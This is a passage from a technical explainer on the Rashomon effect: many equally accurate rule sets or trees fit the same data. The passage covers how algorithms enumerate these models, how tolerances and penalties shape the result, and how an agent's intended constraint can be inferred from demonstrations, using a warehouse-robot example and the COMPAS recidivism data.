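# Many equally accurate rule sets and the problem of identifying a system's real constraints

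## What does it mean for several rule sets to fit equally well?

In statistics and machine learning, the Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. It matters most to people who want more than good predictions. For example, a manager who has watched a warehouse robot for a month, or an auditor with a log of past loan decisions, may want to know which rule the system follows. Several short lists of if-then rules can each reproduce everything in the log but give different answers in situations nobody has logged. Two lines of research are relevant to this problem. In one, researchers collect all the models that fit nearly as well as the best one. In the other, they try to infer from the behaviour of a person or machine which constraint it was following.

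The statistician Breiman (2001) named the effect after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to a violent incident give very different accounts of it in court. His main example was linear regression. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, so each equation would give a reader a different idea of which variables matter. Rudin (2025) concludes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that anyone who models how data arise could not determine which model generated the data.

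### The basic terms

A *demonstration* is a recorded example, or a sequence of examples, of what an agent did in a situation. A *rule* is an if-then statement with one or more conditions, and it applies when all of them hold. A *rule set* is a collection of rules that gives a positive answer when at least one of them applies, and a negative answer otherwise. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis, 2024) uses rule sets of this form.

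A *constraint* is a restriction on what an agent does. A rule set can express a constraint if its positive answer means "keep out" or "refuse". The *intended constraint* is the restriction the demonstrator was following, rather than one that merely fits the demonstrations. A *candidate* is any rule set or constraint that fits the demonstrations well enough not to be ruled out.

*Loss* is a number that grows as the fit gets worse. In the simplest version it is the share of demonstrations on which the rule set gives the wrong answer. Many researchers add a charge for length, because short rule sets are easier to read and less likely to fit accidents in the data. Ciaperoni and colleagues score a rule set S as

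f(S) = ℓ(S) + λ|S|

where ℓ(S) is the share of wrong answers, |S| is the number of rules and λ is the price of each rule.

The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models in a chosen class whose loss is within a stated *tolerance* of the best. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, writes it in the usual way:

R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

F is the class of models, L(f) is the loss of model f on the data, L* is the lowest loss that any model in F achieves, and ε is the tolerance. The analyst chooses F, L and ε, and changing any of them can change which models are in the set.

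*Model multiplicity* means that many different models have nearly equal accuracy. *Predictive multiplicity* means that such models give different answers for the same individual or situation.

### The warehouse example

Suppose a robot reaches the end of a warehouse aisle and either enters or stays out. Three yes-or-no inputs describe the situation: whether the floor is wet, whether a person is present, and whether it is the night shift. That makes eight possible situations, and an observer has demonstrations of four. The robot enters when the aisle is dry and empty and stays out when it is wet and a person is present, both by day and by night.

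| Wet floor | Person present | Night shift | Demonstrated | "wet" | "person" | "wet and person" | "wet or person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | enters | enter | enter | enter | enter |
| no | no | yes | enters | enter | enter | enter | enter |
| yes | yes | no | stays out | stay out | stay out | stay out | stay out |
| yes | yes | yes | stays out | stay out | stay out | stay out | stay out |
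| yes | no | no | – | stay out | enter | enter | stay out |
| yes | no | yes | – | stay out | enter | enter | stay out |
| no | yes | no | – | enter | stay out | enter | stay out |
| no | yes | yes | – | enter | stay out | enter | stay out |

There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign an answer to each of the eight situations. The demonstrations fix four of the answers and leave the other four open, so 2⁴ = 16 functions fit perfectly. Four of the 16 ignore the night shift, and they fill the last four columns of the table: stay out if the floor is wet, if a person is present, if both hold, or if either holds. These four agree when a wet floor and a person are both present or both absent, as is the case in every demonstration. They disagree only in a wet aisle with nobody in it or a dry aisle with somebody in it. If the intended constraint was to keep away from people, a second robot built to follow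 the "wet" rule will drive into a dry aisle where a person is standing, even though it would have scored perfectly on the demonstrations.

The other twelve functions depend on the shift in at least one kind of aisle. One of them is "stay out if the floor is wet and a person is present, or if the floor is wet at night". The observer has seen the robot do the same thing by day and by night, but only in dry, empty aisles and in wet, occupied ones. The observer has not seen it in a wet, empty aisle, so the shift could matter there.

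All 16 functions have a loss of zero, so they make up the Rashomon set at tolerance zero. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) states that when the tolerance ε is 0, the set contains every model that reaches the minimum loss, and that the set never shrinks as ε grows. In the warehouse, the set stays at 16 functions until ε reaches 0.25, which allows one wrong answer in four, and then it grows to 80. At 0.5 it holds 176 of the 256 functions, including "always enter".

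The class of models also matters. The rules of Ciaperoni and colleagues can require a feature to be present but not absent. With the three warehouse inputs, such rules can express only 9 of the 16 functions. If the analyst adds "day shift" as a separate input, the rules can express all 16. The penalty on length matters too. At λ = 0.1, the default in their experiments, "wet", "person" and "wet and person" each score 0.1 because each is a single rule. "Wet or person" takes two rules and scores 0.2. Any tolerance below 0.1 therefore excludes the most cautious of the four candidates because of its length, not because of anything the robot does.

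A quantity or constraint is *identifiable* if, under the stated assumptions, unlimited data of the available kind would determine it uniquely. The intended constraint in the warehouse is not identifiable from demonstrations like these. A million more visits to the same four situations would not rule out any of the 16 remaining functions, although more data does reduce some other kinds of ambiguity.

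### Three kinds of equality

Two models can differ only in how they are written. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of questions, can compute "wet and person" by asking about either the floor or the person first. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) defines two trees as *predictively equivalent* if they give the same prediction on every possible input. No complete observation can distinguish such trees, but the order of questions can still matter when an observation is incomplete. If nobody checked the floor, the tree that asks about the floor first cannot continue, while the other tree can still answer "enter" for an empty aisle.

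Duplicates of this sort inflate the count of good models, sometimes by a lot. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,785 near-best trees for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal histories used to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. Dropping trivial redundancies left about 3,913 trees, and merging every group of trees that compute the same function left about 2,135. On a dataset about shopping coupons, the count fell from 666 to 55. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that the merging procedure never merges trees that differ in function, but can miss some duplicates unless the software runs in a strictly repeatable way. The true number of distinct functions for COMPAS may therefore be somewhat lower than 2,135.

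Equality can also mean that two different functions agree on every demonstration but differ elsewhere. "Wet" and "person" are equal only in this sense. Parikh describes a milder version from ordinary statistics, in which two predictors have a correlation of about 0.99. A model that relies on the first has nearly the same error as a model that relies on the second, although the two imply quite different relationships. In the warehouse record, the correlation between wet floor and person is exactly 1. The candidates have perfect scores, so checking them again on the same record cannot show which constraint was intended.

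In the loosest sense, rule sets fit equally well when they have similar accuracy but make different errors on the data. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (Mata, Kanamori and Arimura, 2022) gives an example from COMPAS using rule lists, which are like rule sets except that the rules are ordered and the first one that applies determines the answer. One list is right 62.5% of the time and the other 60.9%, yet they disagree on 32.5% of cases. When two yes-or-no predictions disagree, exactly one is right. So, if all three figures refer to the same records, the more accurate list alone is right on about 17% of cases and the less accurate one alone on about 15%. These errors nearly cancel, leaving an accuracy gap of only 1.6 points. Unlike in the warehouse, the data here contain the correct answer for each disputed case, but overall they don't favour either list by much.

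### Two rule sets for predicting reoffending

Ciaperoni and colleagues give two rule sets for COMPAS that also fit about equally well. Both predict that anyone with more than three prior crimes will reoffend, but their second rules differ.

| Rule set | Answers "will reoffend" if | Accuracy | Racial disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-based | more than three prior crimes, or aged 18–25 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
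| Gender-based | more than three prior crimes, or male with one to three prior crimes | 0.62 | 0.09 |

The disparity, which is the absolute difference between racial groups in the rate of "will reoffend" predictions, is 19 percentage points for the age-based rule set and 9 for the gender-based one. The two rule sets also give different predictions for some individuals. Only the age-based one predicts that a 22-year-old woman with no prior crimes will reoffend, and only the gender-based one predicts that a 40-year-old man with one prior crime will.

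Whether these two rule sets are equally good depends on how much three points of accuracy matter. On the dataset's 6,489 records, three points is roughly 195 extra wrong predictions, which may seem tolerable when the better rule set is wrong about 35% of the time anyway. The gap looks larger when compared with how much the rule sets improve on a simple baseline. According to Mata and colleagues' figures, predicting "will not reoffend" for everyone would be right 55.2% of the time. The age-based rule set improves on that by about 10 points and the gender-based one by about 7, so the gap is close to a third of the better rule set's improvement and hard to dismiss as negligible.

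The full collection from which Ciaperoni and colleagues took the pair includes rule sets with accuracy as low as 0.56, less than one percentage point better than answering "no" for everyone, so calling all of it near-optimal seems generous. The penalty on length can distort the comparison further. It affects both rule sets in the pair equally, since each has two rules, but at λ = 0.1 it would rank both below an empty rule set, which answers "no" for everyone and incurs no penalty. The age-based rule set would have a loss of 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.55, compared with 0.448 for the empty one.

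### How much tolerance is too much?

Mata and colleagues counted the good rule lists for COMPAS at different tolerances. They found 5,679 with a tolerance of nine percentage points and 11,446 with ten. The number jumps because their best list is wrong 34.8% of the time, so at ten points a list that always answers "no" qualifies, as do many others that are no more accurate. Even with a tolerance of one point, which excludes these lists, 29% of people get a different answer from at least one good list than from the best one.

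Researchers have no common standard for the tolerance. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) lets it depend on the application, and measures it from a reference model that performs satisfactorily but need not be the best. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) describes a 1–3% drop in accuracy as typical, which would put the COMPAS pair right at the edge of that range.

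Others set the tolerance as a fraction of the best score. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026), on forecasting models, uses 5% because one absolute tolerance would admit sets of very different quality on different datasets. That concern is fair, since a tolerance of three percentage points allows relatively few extra errors when the best model is wrong 35% of the time, but allows errors to double when it is wrong 3% of the time. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a larger tolerance, 15%, because the size of the set had levelled off around that value.

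*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) sets the tolerance at the smallest gap between two models' error rates for which their confidence intervals no longer overlap. This gap depends on the error rate, the confidence level and the number of records. With 95% intervals and an error rate of 35%, it is roughly 2.4 percentage points for 6,489 records and roughly 7 for the 721 records that Mata and colleagues held back for testing.

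These conventions come from different tasks and use different measures of loss, so applying them to COMPAS is only an exercise, but it shows how much the result depends on which convention is used.

| Convention | Highest error allowed if the best is 0.35 | Does the gender-based rule set (0.38) qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the best loss, as in Breiman's regressions | 0.354 | no |
| 1–3 points of accuracy (*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*) | 0.36 to 0.38 | only at the upper end |
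| 5% of the best loss (*Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*) | 0.368 | no |
| 15% of the best loss (*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*) | 0.403 | yes |
| Overlapping intervals, 6,489 records (*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*) | about 0.374 | no |
| Overlapping intervals, 721 records | about 0.42 | yes |

The statistical test looks like the least arbitrary of these. It checks only whether there is enough data to distinguish two error rates, which is narrower than what people usually want to know. Almost all rule sets count as equally accurate on a small dataset and almost none do on a very large one, even though the number of extra mistakes per thousand people and the racial disparity may be the same in both.

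Comparing models two at a time also causes a problem, because one model can count as equal to two others that don't count as equal to each other. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, places two models in the same Rashomon set if they differ by no more than a threshold on each chosen measure of performance. With a threshold of 0.03, accuracies of 0.65 and 0.62 count as equal, and so do 0.62 and 0.59, but 0.65 and 0.59 do not. Parikh's formula avoids this by comparing every model with the best one.

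An analyst trying to recover an intended constraint can set the tolerance too low as well as too high. Suppose the warehouse robot is meant to keep away from people, but a faulty sensor let it drive into a wet, occupied aisle on the only recorded night visit to one. The rule "person" now gets one demonstration in four wrong. Sixteen functions still fit perfectly, but all of them send the robot into wet, occupied aisles at night, so a tolerance of zero excludes the intended constraint. A tolerance of 0.25 includes it, along with 79 other functions.

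## How are all the good rule sets found and counted?

An observer can check the 256 warehouse functions one at a time, but larger problems have too many rule sets for this. Fifty candidate rules can form 2⁵⁰ rule sets, or about 10¹⁵, and each further rule doubles the number. To collect a whole Rashomon set, researchers need a way to eliminate most rule sets without checking them individually.

### Branch and bound

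Ciaperoni and colleagues begin with a fixed list of candidate rules, usually the 50 that apply to the most records. They look for every rule set S whose score f(S), the error ℓ(S) plus λ for each rule, is at most a threshold θ. This threshold is an absolute limit, not a distance from the best score. The error is the share of records wrongly labeled "yes" (false positives, ℓₚ(S)) plus the share wrongly labeled "no" (false negatives, ℓ₀(S)).

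Adding a rule never reduces the false positives. A rule set answers "yes" when at least one of its rules applies, so an extra rule can turn a "no" into a "yes" but not the reverse. If a rule set wrongly keeps the robot out of a dry, empty aisle, no additional rule will let the robot in. Extra rules can fix false negatives, and at best they fix all of them. Leaving the false negatives out therefore gives a lower bound:

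b(S) = ℓₚ(S) + λ|S|

Every rule set that contains S has at least as many false positives and rules as S, so it cannot score below b(S). If b(S) is above θ, then S and every rule set that contains it fail.

The search algorithm, BBenum, uses the bound as follows:

1. Number the candidate rules and put the empty rule set in a queue.
2. Take the rule set at the front of the queue and add one rule with a higher number than any it already has. The numbering ensures that each combination comes up only once.
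3. Compute b for the enlarged rule set. If it is above θ, drop the rule set and never extend it.
4. Otherwise compute the full score f, and output the rule set if f is at most θ.
5. Put the rule set in the queue only if b + λ is at most θ. This is the look-ahead bound: if one more rule would already cost too much, there is no point in trying any.
6. Try the remaining higher-numbered rules in the same way, then take the next rule set, until the queue is empty.

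In the four warehouse demonstrations, "stay out" is the positive answer, and the three candidate rules are considered in the order "night", "wet", "person", with λ = 0.1 and θ = 0.25. "Night" wrongly applies to one of the four demonstrations, so its bound is b = 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. This is above θ, so one check eliminates all four rule sets that contain "night". "Wet" has no false positives and scores 0.1, so it goes into both the output and the queue, as does "person". Extending "wet" gives "wet or person", which scores 0.2 and also qualifies. Adding a third rule would raise the bound to 0.3, which is above θ, so the search stops. It has found all three qualifying rule sets by examining four of the seven possible rule sets.

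A third bound limits the number of rules. If S has bound b(S), the remaining budget allows at most (θ − b(S))/λ further rules, rounded down. The paper's theorem compares this figure with the number of rules S already has, which counts their penalty twice. Taken literally, it would reject "wet or person" in the example above, because the remaining budget of 0.05 allows no further rules and the rule set already has two. The mistake seems confined to the printed statement, because the program's counts match those of a general-purpose solver on all four test datasets.

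Ciaperoni and colleagues also timed the search with each bound switched off in turn. Running time rose by 90% without the look-ahead bound, 65% without the size bound, and 7% without the basic bound. The basic bound's small effect is expected, because any rule set that fails it also fails the look-ahead bound.

### Estimating the count without a full list

Ciaperoni and colleagues state that listing the Rashomon set is *#P-hard*. This means a method that could list it quickly in every case would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding values that make a logical formula true. Computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

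A map of towns and roads shows why counting good rule sets can be hard. Suppose each road is a record with the correct answer "yes", and each town has a rule that applies to the roads ending there. A rule set gets every record right exactly when every road has at least one end in a chosen town. If λ is so small that the total penalty for using all the rules is less than the penalty for one mistake, and θ equals that total, the Rashomon set contains exactly the rule sets that make no mistakes. Counting them is the same as counting vertex covers, which is #P-hard. This is a worst-case result, so a search may still be quick on a particular dataset.

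When the full list would be too long, Ciaperoni and colleagues estimate its length in one of two ways. One, ApproxCount, divides the rule sets into random cells. It picks a random group of candidate rules, then tosses a coin to decide whether to keep the rule sets that include an even number of them or those that include an odd number. Each condition removes about half the rule sets, so k conditions leave one cell out of 2ᵏ. The program adds conditions until the cell is small enough to list completely, then multiplies the number of good rule sets in it by 2ᵏ. For example, with 8 conditions and 11 good rule sets in the cell, the estimate is 11 × 256 = 2,816. The program repeats this for many random cells and takes the median estimate.

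Listing the rule sets in a cell is fast because the cell's conditions fix some choices in advance. If a condition requires rules 2 and 3 to be both included or both excluded, the search only has to branch on one of them. The search then prunes the remaining options using the same bounds as before.

The method formally guarantees that its estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The experiments use ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, so the guaranteed chance of being within a factor of 1.2 is only 10%. The estimates on four datasets were far better than this, but the theory did not ensure that they would be.

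The other method, BBsts, samples the search tree. It goes through the candidate rules in small blocks and keeps a limited random selection of partial rule sets after each block. It averages the number of ways these partial sets can grow in the next block, then multiplies the averages across blocks to estimate the number of good rule sets. It is usually the fastest method for large problems, but its counts have no accuracy guarantee.

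The comparison below uses 30 candidate rules. The Voting data are for predicting US politicians' party, and the Credit data are for credit scoring.

| Method | Voting: count | Voting: seconds | Credit: count | Credit: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound (exact) | 364 | 0.022 | 2,807 | 0.068 |
| Search without pruning (exact) | 364 | 29,981.5 | 2,807 | 31,161.3 |
| General-purpose solver (exact) | 364 | 2.072 | 2,807 | 18.789 |
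| Random cells | 364 | 0.027 | 2,810 | 1.558 |
| Search-tree sampling | 289 | 0.044 | 2,465 | 0.765 |
| Importance sampling | 701 | 17.445 | 3,641 | 13.919 |

On the Credit data, pruning cut the time from more than eight hours to less than a tenth of a second. Both estimation methods took longer than the exact search on this data, and they are worth using only when the threshold is high enough to make the list very long.

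Importance sampling estimated the counts poorly. It draws a million random rule sets, favouring rules that are accurate on their own, and then corrects for that bias. It overestimated the Voting count by 93% and the Credit count by 30%. It found only 2 of the 15 good rule sets on a poisonous-mushroom dataset and none of the 21 on COMPAS. Good rule sets are rare among random ones, and the sampling doesn't account for overlap between rules, so two accurate rules that apply to the same cases look more useful together than they are.

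### Which rule sets do the thresholds let in?

These results show that the search is fast and exact. Whether the rule sets it counts are any good depends on θ and λ. On COMPAS, predicting "will not reoffend" for everyone is wrong 44.8% of the time, and the opposite prediction is wrong 55.2% of the time. Ciaperoni and colleagues use λ = 0.1 and thresholds from 0.5 to 1.1. The highest error that can qualify is θ minus the penalty:

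| Threshold θ | One rule | Two rules | Three rules | Four rules | Five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 1.1 | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |

At a threshold of 0.7, a one-rule set can qualify even if it does worse than both constant predictions. At 1.1, every one-rule set qualifies, and so does any five-rule set that predicts "will reoffend" for everyone, since it scores 0.552 + 0.5 = 1.052. Fifty rules can form more than two million five-rule sets, so much of the growth in the count at high thresholds can come from rule sets that nobody would want.

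The empty rule set scores 0.448, so a single rule would need an error below 34.8% to beat it. A threshold of 0.7 is therefore equivalent to a tolerance of about 0.25, much larger than the usual few percentage points.

The 2,807 rule sets for the Credit data have the same problem. Predicting "no" for everyone is wrong about 44.5% of the time, but the threshold of 0.8 allows single rules that are wrong up to 70% of the time. The mushroom count is more meaningful because, with a threshold of 0.5, each of the 15 rule sets can be wrong on at most 40% of records, while always predicting "no" is wrong on 48%.

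The printed COMPAS settings cannot be right. The comparison lists a threshold of 0.3, which would require a single rule to have an error of 20% or less. Even the most accurate rule sets in the paper's COMPAS example are wrong 35% of the time, so the count should be zero, not the reported 21. The settings given for the test of the bounds, θ = 0.25 and λ = 0.05, would also exclude every rule set.

A more useful count would need a smaller penalty and a threshold close to the best score. With λ = 0.01 and θ = 0.4, a single rule could be wrong on up to 39% of records and a five-rule set on up to 35%. The search would also be harder, because each extra rule would add only 0.01 to the score and the look-ahead bound would prune less. The times in the table may be much shorter than an analyst would see with sensible settings.

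### Rule lists and decision trees

Later rules in a rule list cannot change an answer that an earlier rule has given, so any false positives and false negatives among the records already covered are final. This gives a tighter lower bound than for rule sets, where a later rule can still correct a false negative. Trees have a similar advantage, because each question splits the records into two groups that the search can handle separately.

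Mata and colleagues used this property in CorelsEnum, which builds rule lists one rule at a time and abandons a list when its final errors exceed the limit. It also skips lists that merely reorder neighbouring rules with the same answer. It outputs each list as it finds it, so it doesn't need to keep them all in memory. On COMPAS it produced 23,354 lists of up to three rules, counting the default rule, in 1,058 seconds. An earlier method, which solves a new optimisation problem for each list, had found 40 after 6,021 seconds.

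Most of those 23,354 lists are not good models. The paper's introduction gives this count for a tolerance of 15 percentage points, but its results section gives it for no limit. With 64 conditions and two possible answers per rule, there are only 64² × 2³ = 32,768 candidate lists, so the program output 71% of them. The comparison shows how quickly the program can go through the whole class. The counts at smaller tolerances better indicate how many plausible lists there are.

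Decision trees are a harder case because there are so many of them, about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ of depth four with 20 yes-or-no features. In 2022 Xin and colleagues introduced TreeFARMS, which finds every near-best tree with a limited number of leaves. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes the programs that followed. SORTeD (2026) is also exact, but like TreeFARMS it needs time and memory that grow exponentially with the depth and the number of features. RESPLIT (2025) solves smaller subproblems exactly and combines the results approximately. It can handle larger problems, but it misses more of the near-best trees, and the computation per tree is still exponential in the worst case.

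Heile and colleagues' program, PRAXIS, avoids much of the work by estimating how promising a question is before exploring it. For each possible first question, it divides the records into two groups and runs a fast tree-building method, the *proxy*, on each. If the two trees' combined loss exceeds the allowed maximum, PRAXIS drops the question. Otherwise it searches both groups for more trees.

Suppose the budget is 100, and a tree's penalty is 1 for each mistake plus a fixed amount for each leaf. If the proxy finds trees with penalties of 40 and 50 for the left and right groups, the total is 90, so PRAXIS keeps the question. It then looks for all trees in the left group with penalties up to 50, the budget left after subtracting the penalty of the proxy's tree on the right. If it finds a left tree with a penalty of only 35, the right group's budget rises to 65. PRAXIS keeps adjusting the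 two budgets until neither group yields a better tree.

The default proxy tries every question, quickly completes the tree after each one, keeps the best question and repeats this further down the tree. With n records, k features and a maximum depth of d, PRAXIS takes time proportional to at most n k³ d³ for each tree in the Rashomon set. The other three programs have no such polynomial limit per tree.

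PRAXIS is faster, but it can miss trees. If the proxy builds a poor tree where a good one exists, PRAXIS may discard a question used by trees in the set. Heile and colleagues report that it regularly recovers almost the whole set and is orders of magnitude faster than its competitors. It would miss nothing if the proxy were perfect, and a modified version is guaranteed to find every near-best tree with the simple shape of a rule list.

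High recall, which means finding a large share of the true set, is enough for many statistics about the set, but someone looking for one intended constraint may still miss it. The trees most likely to be missed are probably those whose first question looks useless until several later questions follow it, and the constraint a demonstrator was following could have that form.

### Searching across several kinds of model

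A model can be among the best decision trees and still be poor compared with other kinds of model. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a Rashomon set over several model classes. It includes models from every combination of fitting method and hyperparameters (settings such as a tree's maximum depth), provided their loss is within a tolerance of the lowest loss from any method. "CASH" stands for combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation.

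Ewald and colleagues' algorithm, TruVaRImp, fits models for only some of the settings and uses a statistical model to predict the loss for the rest, with a margin of uncertainty. It classifies a setting as in or out of the set of good models when the whole margin lies on one side of the cutoff. The cutoff is also uncertain because it depends on the best loss, which is unknown at the start. At each step the algorithm tests the setting that would most reduce the uncertainty about the losses of models that might be best or are still undecided. Ewald and colleagues tried this on nine datasets, with 8,000 settings for each model class and a tolerance of 5% of the best loss. On average, it identified members of the set more accurately than the alternatives, including random testing and ordinary optimisation.

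On COMPAS, the set contains models from every class, including 178 gradient boosting models (combinations of many small trees), 66 neural networks and 33 single trees from a standard method. On the breast cancer and car evaluation data, no single decision tree performs well enough to be included. TreeFARMS still returns a Rashomon set for those datasets, but its members are only known to be nearly as good as the best tree.

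The approach can miss rival rules because each combination of settings gives only one fitted model. If "wet" and "person" fit equally well, a program that always breaks ties in favor of "wet" may never return "person", even across thousands of settings. A complete enumeration of a small class will find both.

Li, Barnard and Deng (2026), in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, aim to find a small sample of good models that differ in how much they rely on each input. Their method works with any kind of model and any loss. On a synthetic task and five real datasets, it covered a range of explanations at least comparable to that of exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS, with up to about 100 times fewer models. The sample is useful for finding contrasting models, but because the models are chosen for variety, it doesn't show how common each kind is in the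 full set.

### The Rashomon ratio

A count of good models means little unless we also know how many models there were to choose from. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the *Rashomon ratio* as the size of the Rashomon set divided by the size of the whole model class. If the class is finite and every model has equal weight, the ratio is the share of models that are good. In the warehouse, the ratio is 16/256, or about 6%, at a tolerance of zero, and 80/256, or about 31%, at a tolerance of 0.25.

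The ratio depends heavily on the class. If warehouse rules can only require a feature to be present, they can express 19 functions, of which 9 fit perfectly, so the ratio at zero tolerance is 47% with the same demonstrations. For the Credit data, 2,807 rule sets out of all 2³⁰ − 1 give a ratio of about 0.00026%. Most of the 2³⁰ − 1 rule sets have more than eight rules and cannot qualify, because their penalty alone exceeds 0.8. Leaving them out keeps the same 2,807 good rule sets but raises the ratio to 0.032%, which is more than a hundred times as high.

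Semenova and colleagues measured the ratio on 38 datasets for decision trees of depth seven, with a tolerance of five percentage points. They call ratios of about 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ percent large, and ratios of 10⁻⁴⁰ percent or less small. Heile and colleagues cite these figures from the 2022 version of the work, *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, to show that even a large Rashomon set is a very small part of the search space. The ratios above 10% that readers may also see attributed to the work cannot be for these trees, because they would be about 10³⁸ times too high.

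The sampling method suggests where both numbers could come from. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, each labelled "yes" or "no", so there are 2¹²⁸ ways to label them. One particular labelling is about 2.9 × 10⁻³⁷ percent of the total. The sampler gave every leaf the correct label for the training data and then corrected for that choice. A ratio of 10⁻³⁷ percent therefore means that about a third of the sampled trees were good with those labels, and 10⁻³⁸ percent means about 3%. A figure above 10% would be plausible as that share, or as the ratio for a much smaller class of models, but the share and the ratio are not comparable.

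Semenova and colleagues mainly asked whether a large ratio implies that a simple model can be as good as a complex one. Their simplest argument assumes that the simple models are a random selection from the complex class. If the Rashomon ratio is r, the chance that m simple models all miss the Rashomon set is at most (1 − r)ᵐ. With a ratio of 1%, 459 simple models are enough for a 99% chance that at least one is good. A table in the paper lists about 5 × 10⁻⁸ percent as the ratio needed with 100,000 simple models, but the paper's formula gives about 0.005%. At a ratio of 10⁻³⁷ percent, a 99% chance would require more than 10³⁹ simple models.

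Simple models are not a random selection, however, so a further theorem relies on how they are spread out. If every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and small changes to a model change its loss only slightly, then a Rashomon set with room for many well-separated models contains many simple ones. These conditions are more realistic than random selection, but often hard to check.

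In experiments, Semenova and colleagues fitted five kinds of model to each dataset, from logistic regression and single trees to large combinations of trees. Wherever the ratio was large, all five had training accuracies within about five points of each other and were nearly as accurate on new data. The five sometimes also performed alike when the measured ratio was small. An analyst who finds that a simple method matches several complex ones therefore has some reason to look for more good simple models, but cannot estimate from that match how many there are.

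## How is a constraint inferred from what a demonstrator avoids?

Programs such as BBenum score a rule set by how well it matches each recorded decision, without considering what the demonstrator gave up by making that decision. Suppose a warehouse robot can reach a shelf in two minutes through the nearest aisle but always takes a three-minute route. If the robot's task is to save time and the short route is physically open, the extra minute suggests that something forbids the short route. A robot that takes the fastest route reveals much less about its constraints, because it would take that route with or without most of them.

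Researchers usually describe such problems with a *Markov decision process*, which specifies the possible states (for example, the robot's positions), the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state, the starting states, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions, and its reward is the sum of the rewards for each step. If each minute has a reward of −1, the two-minute route has a reward of −2. A constraint forbids some combinations of state and action, and so rules out every trajectory that contains one of them.

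The observer normally knows everything in this description except the constraint. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that researchers assume the reward is known because otherwise many combinations of reward and constraint could explain the same demonstrations.

### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a demonstrator usually takes good trajectories but sometimes takes worse ones. The probability of a trajectory ξ with reward R(ξ) is

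P(ξ) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z

Z is the sum of e^(βR) over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities total 1. The number β measures how closely the demonstrator sticks to the best trajectories. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and at very large β it always takes the best one. Scobee and Sastry absorb β into the reward, which amounts to setting β to 1.

A constraint C removes trajectories from the sum, which makes the remaining ones more probable. If N independent demonstrations all respect C, their joint probability is

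P(D | C) = (1 / Z(C)^N) × the product of e^(R(ξ)) over the demonstrations

If any demonstration breaks C, the probability is zero. Otherwise, C affects the probability only through Z(C), because the rewards of the demonstrations don't depend on C. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that makes Z(C) smallest without excluding a demonstration. It removes the trajectories that an unconstrained demonstrator would have been most likely to take.

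Suppose the robot has three routes with rewards −2, −3 and −5, and it takes the second on every trip.

| Forbidden routes | Z | Probability of one trip | Probability of ten trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.192 | 0.26 | 0.0000014 |
| third | 0.185 | 0.27 | 0.0000020 |
| first | 0.057 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| first and third | 0.050 | 1 | 1 |

After ten trips, a ban on the first route is about 200,000 times as likely as no ban at all. The evidence that the third route is also banned grows by a factor of only 1.14 per trip, to about 3.6 after ten.

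### Why likelihood alone forbids too much

The last row of the table has the highest likelihood even though the robot gave up nothing by avoiding the third route. An extra ban that excludes no demonstration can only shrink Z or leave it unchanged, so it never lowers the likelihood. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any set of states and actions can serve as the constraint, the most likely one always forbids everything the demonstrator did not do.

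Whether the missing trips on the third route need explaining depends on β, the demonstrator's consistency. If β is 3 instead of 1, a robot that avoids only the first route takes the second with probability 0.998, so the absence of the third needs no explanation. Measuring reward in seconds instead of minutes has the same effect as raising β, because it multiplies every reward by 60. An observer who misjudges the demonstrator's consistency will also misjudge which absences need explaining.

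More data does not always help either. Suppose the first route crosses an aisle that is wet and has a person in it, while the other two routes are dry and empty. "Keep out of wet aisles" and "keep away from people" both rule out only the first route. They have the same Z and give each trip a probability of 0.88, so they remain tied however many trips are observed.

In another layout, the method can prefer the wrong constraint. Suppose the robot's real constraint is to keep away from people, and the third route crosses a wet aisle with nobody in it. "Wet" now blocks the first and third routes and gives each trip along the second a probability of 1, while "person" blocks only the first and gives 0.88. After ten trips along the second route, "wet" is 3.6 times as likely as the real constraint. A robot that avoids only people would take the second route on all ten trips 28% of the time. One trip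 along the third route would rule out "wet".

### Adding one ban at a time

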